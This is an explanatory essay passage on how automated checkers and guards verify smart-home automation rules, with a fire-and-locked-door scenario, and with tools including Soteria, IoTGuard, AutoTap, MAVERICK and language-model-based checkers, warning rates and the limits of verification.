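Refusing an action can do harm too. Celik and colleagues describe a homeowner on holiday who has arranged for a security service to enter her house at a set time. If the door is required to stay locked while she is away, the checker will keep the service out. IoTGuard can ask the user by phone instead of deciding, but the user has to be awake to answer, and during the fire the user was asleep.

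A designer also has to decide what a device does when the checker crashes. If every action needs the checker's permission, a crash would stop Rule 1 from unlocking the door. If every action goes ahead when the checker doesn't answer, the home loses its protection and nobody may notice. The better choice for this door is to require permission for locking but not for unlocking.

Devices can also affect one another by changing conditions in the room. One rule might turn on a heater, which warms the air until another rule opens the window, even though the two rules share no device. *Soteria* does not analyse such effects, according to the comparison of tools in *A Survey of Analysis Methods for Security and Safety verification in IoT Systems* (2022). *EnvGuard* (2023) models how devices and their surroundings affect each other, lets users adapt the requirements, and acts to end violations in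 a way that fits the user's intent.

### Stating a goal instead of writing rules

*AutoTap*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, lets people state a goal and writes the rules for them. From the goal "the window should never be open while it is raining", it produces one rule that closes an open window when rain begins and another that closes the window if somebody opens it during the rain. People can easily forget to write the second rule.

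AutoTap looks for every step that leads from an acceptable state into a forbidden one, such as the hub's switch to "away" during the fire. It then adds or changes rules so that the home either cannot take that step or immediately reverses it. It does not change other steps, so it cannot satisfy the goal about rain by keeping the window shut in sunny weather.

The team asked 71 owners of smart devices what should always or never be true in their homes, and found that seven sentence patterns covered nearly all the answers. It then randomly assigned 78 people to write either rules or goals for seven tasks each, drawn from a set of 14. On every task, people writing goals were more often correct than people writing rules, and the difference was statistically significant for five tasks. The tasks came from the survey, so they probably favoured goals.

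One task was to stop a robot vacuum cleaner from getting caught on a curtain cord that touched the floor when the curtains were open. Fewer than 5 per cent of the people writing rules produced both of the rules they needed, while more than 55 per cent of those writing goals succeeded. A common mistake was to say that "curtain open" and "vacuum on" should always occur together, which would start the vacuum whenever the curtains opened.

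AutoTap wrote working rules for 157 of 158 sets of correct goals. The exception required an oven door to close and lock at the same moment. Software can therefore usually turn correct goals into working rules, but even in this favourable test many people stated the wrong goal, and AutoTap would have written rules to achieve it. People also did not find stating goals easier than writing rules. They gave the goal interface a usability score of 63 out of 100 and the rule interface 70, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

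### Choosing the right requirements

Experts can also write requirements that conflict. One of Soteria's requirements is that the door must be locked when the user is away or asleep, and another is that it must be unlocked when there is smoke. If a fire starts while the family is asleep, no set of rules can meet both. A checker can reveal this conflict, but a person has to decide that escaping matters more than keeping burglars out. Celik and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for finding requirements are often "more art than science".

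A one-word error in a warning can reverse the requirement it states. *IOTGUARD* includes two sample warnings about a door that is about to lock during a fire. One correctly gives the requirement as "the door must not be locked when there is smoke", but the other has "unlocked" instead of "locked". A resident who trusted the second warning might approve locking the door.

A requirement can also repeat the error it should catch. Suppose the family asks for the door to be unlocked during smoke "whenever someone is home", so that an empty house can stay locked. The model represents "someone is home" by the hub's mode, which is "away" at step 2, so the locked door meets the requirement there. The checker would report a violation only at step 3, when the hub switches back to "home". A rule that unlocked the door then would satisfy the requirement, but the door would still lock while the family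 slept and stay locked until a sensor detected someone moving. The original wording is safer because it does not depend on the software correctly detecting whether anyone is home.

### When the code is closed

Soteria has to read an app's source code and IoTGuard has to modify it, but many companies keep their code on their own servers. *MAVERICK* (2023) avoids this problem by putting a checker between the devices and the rest of the system. The checker does not depend on the installed apps or the platform's servers. It uses messages from the devices to keep its own record of the state of the home.

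This approach suits products whose inner workings are secret, but it has two weaknesses. A command that reaches a lock by another route, such as the manufacturer's own connection, never passes through the checker. The checker's record of the home is also only as accurate as the messages it receives. If a motion sensor misses a sleeping family, both the hub and the checker will treat the house as empty.

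A resident can learn less from network traffic, but she can inspect it without the manufacturer's cooperation. IoT Inspector, a free program by researchers at Princeton University, shows which outside servers the devices in a home contact. Such a program could show her that her fridge communicates with an advertising company. Most devices encrypt their data, however, so she would see where the data went and how much was sent, but not what it contained. She would still not know why the fridge ordered one brand of milk instead of another.

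### Explanations that match what happened

Software can also explain a home's actions to the people in it. In *Towards Self-explaining Intelligent Environments*, Autexier and Drechsler describe the need for this in a test flat in Bremen. One program closes the doors at night and reopens them if there is a fire alarm. Another manages automatic wheelchairs and opens doors for them. When both run, a door may open in the middle of the night with no fire and nobody near it. A blue lamp shows that the flat is in night mode, but only to people who already know what the lamp means, and even they can't tell from it why the door is open.

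A full explanation has to combine information from both programs, use words that someone without technical skills can follow, and be true. Autexier and Drechsler want developers to verify that explanations agree with the program's behaviour, because people gradually build their own picture of a system from the explanations they receive. If the flat's explanation blamed the alarm when the door had opened for a wheelchair, a resident would learn to expect the wrong thing.

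They propose nine criteria for designing such systems, based on experience in the flat and visitors' reactions, but do not test a finished explainer. They also leave open how to explain a system whose program is unknown or comes from machine learning, which is the kind residents are least able to inspect for themselves.

An accurate explanation can still leave out information the user needs. In the cold flat, "The heating went off because nobody was home" would accurately describe the software's inference, but the woman would need the sensor readings behind it to find the error.

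### Checkers built on language models

Language models can translate a request in plain language into a formal requirement and explain technical faults in plain language too, so users could need less expertise than the older tools require. *SHACR* (Marghalani and Aljoby, 2026) connects a language model to a knowledge graph, which maps the devices, their possible states and the rules that link them. SHACR scans the rules for conflicts, explains any it finds, proposes a repair and validates it. The graph limits what the model can propose, so the model is less likely to invent a device or an action.

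The evaluation of SHACR covered 203 rules in 70 apartments of a smart building. This setting is more realistic than a handful of flawed apps, but it averages only about three rules per apartment, far fewer than the 20-rule home considered earlier. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) applies language models to fuzzing, which means giving a system many generated inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzing can find faults that nobody suspected, but unlike a complete search of a model, it cannot prove that none remain.

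A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an assistant writes a wrong rule 10 per cent of the time and a checker misses 10 per cent of wrong rules. If their mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of rules will be wrong and pass the check. But if both use the same language model and misread requests in the same way, the figure could be close to 10 per cent. A checker from another company would help somewhat, and one that uses ordinary code for the final check would help more.

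Which checker is useful also depends on what the language model does in the home. Soteria requires a home to respond the same way each time a situation recurs, and reports anything else as a safety violation. An assistant that writes new commands for each request would fail this test. A checker of this kind can still examine a fixed rule that the assistant has written. For an assistant that decides as it goes along, only a checker that examines each action, such as IoTGuard, is of much use.

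### Too many warnings, or too much trust

False warnings can make a good checker useless. Suppose two of the 190 pairs of rules in the 20-rule home are harmful, and a checker detects 85 per cent of harmful pairs but flags 5 per cent of the other 188. On average, it will give about 1.7 correct warnings and 9.4 false ones, so about one warning in seven will be correct. A resident who has looked into four or five false warnings may reasonably stop reading any of them.

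A clean result can also mislead her. With the same invented figures, the checker has about a 28 per cent chance (1 − 0.85²) of missing at least one of the two harmful pairs, so "No problems found" is a poor reason to stop testing the front door.

In *Living without a safety net in an Intelligent Environment*, Augusto, McCullagh and Augusto-Walkden (2011) argue that testing and verification do not make systems "bullet proof", and that relatives and carers may relax once a system seems to work and then be absent when it fails. They offer the second point as a hypothesis, without measurements, but it fits how people behave when they oversee reliable automation. A checker could make relatives and carers relax further by giving them a second system to rely on.

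The number of warnings depends partly on what the checker looks for. A program that reports every unusual interaction will soon annoy people, while one that reports only locked exits, open doors and disabled alarms might send two messages a year. The narrower program would miss many nuisances, but residents can usually notice those themselves.

### Checking the checker

Someone also has to find out whether the checker works. *VetIoT* (2023) addresses this for programs that block actions at run time, and rebuilds IoTGuard from its published description to examine it. This work is useful, but few residents could do it, and it has to be repeated when the checker changes. Using a second program to check the first doesn't remove the problem, because someone must check that program too.

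Defenders of auditing software can reply that the checker can be simpler than the home. Suppose a small device sits between the hub and the front-door lock and blocks any command to lock the door while there is smoke. It handles only two commands, "lock" and "unlock", and two conditions, smoke and no smoke, so an engineer can read the whole program and test all four cases in an afternoon. The test results stay valid when the resident buys a robot vacuum cleaner or the hub's maker replaces its language model, so independent experts could certify the design once for thousands of homes.

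A small device can still be faulty. Augusto and colleagues recall that an error in a lookup table made Intel's 1994 Pentium processor get some divisions slightly wrong, even though Intel had far more resources than most makers of door locks. But anyone could repeat the faulty division and get the same wrong answer. Such a repeatable fault is much easier to find and prove than one that depends on the rest of the house.

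The reply holds for the door only if several things are true:

- Every command to lock the door passes through the guard, including commands from the manufacturer's server.
- The guard gets its signal directly from a smoke detector and does not rely on the hub to say whether there is a fire.
- The manufacturer cannot change the guard in a routine update.
- Nearly everyone agrees on the requirement.

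It does not hold for the woman's heating, because a program that checked whether the flat should be warm would need data on whether she was in, what she was doing and what temperature she liked. It would need more sensors and its own record of her habits, and would soon be as complicated as the software it was checking. A small guard also cannot determine whether the father with dementia should be allowed out at night.

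Residents can test a simple guard themselves, but they need a test that imitates a real fire. In the source code of Soteria's example smoke alarm, testing the detector only records a message. The siren and the sprinkler valve respond only when the detector reports smoke. The test would therefore show that the detector could send a signal, but not whether the valve would open. Manufacturers should provide a drill that sends the same signal as real smoke and lets the resident try to lock the door during the drill.

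The family should still have an inside handle that opens the door by hand. The guard would be worth having even with that handle, because an unlocked door also lets firefighters in.
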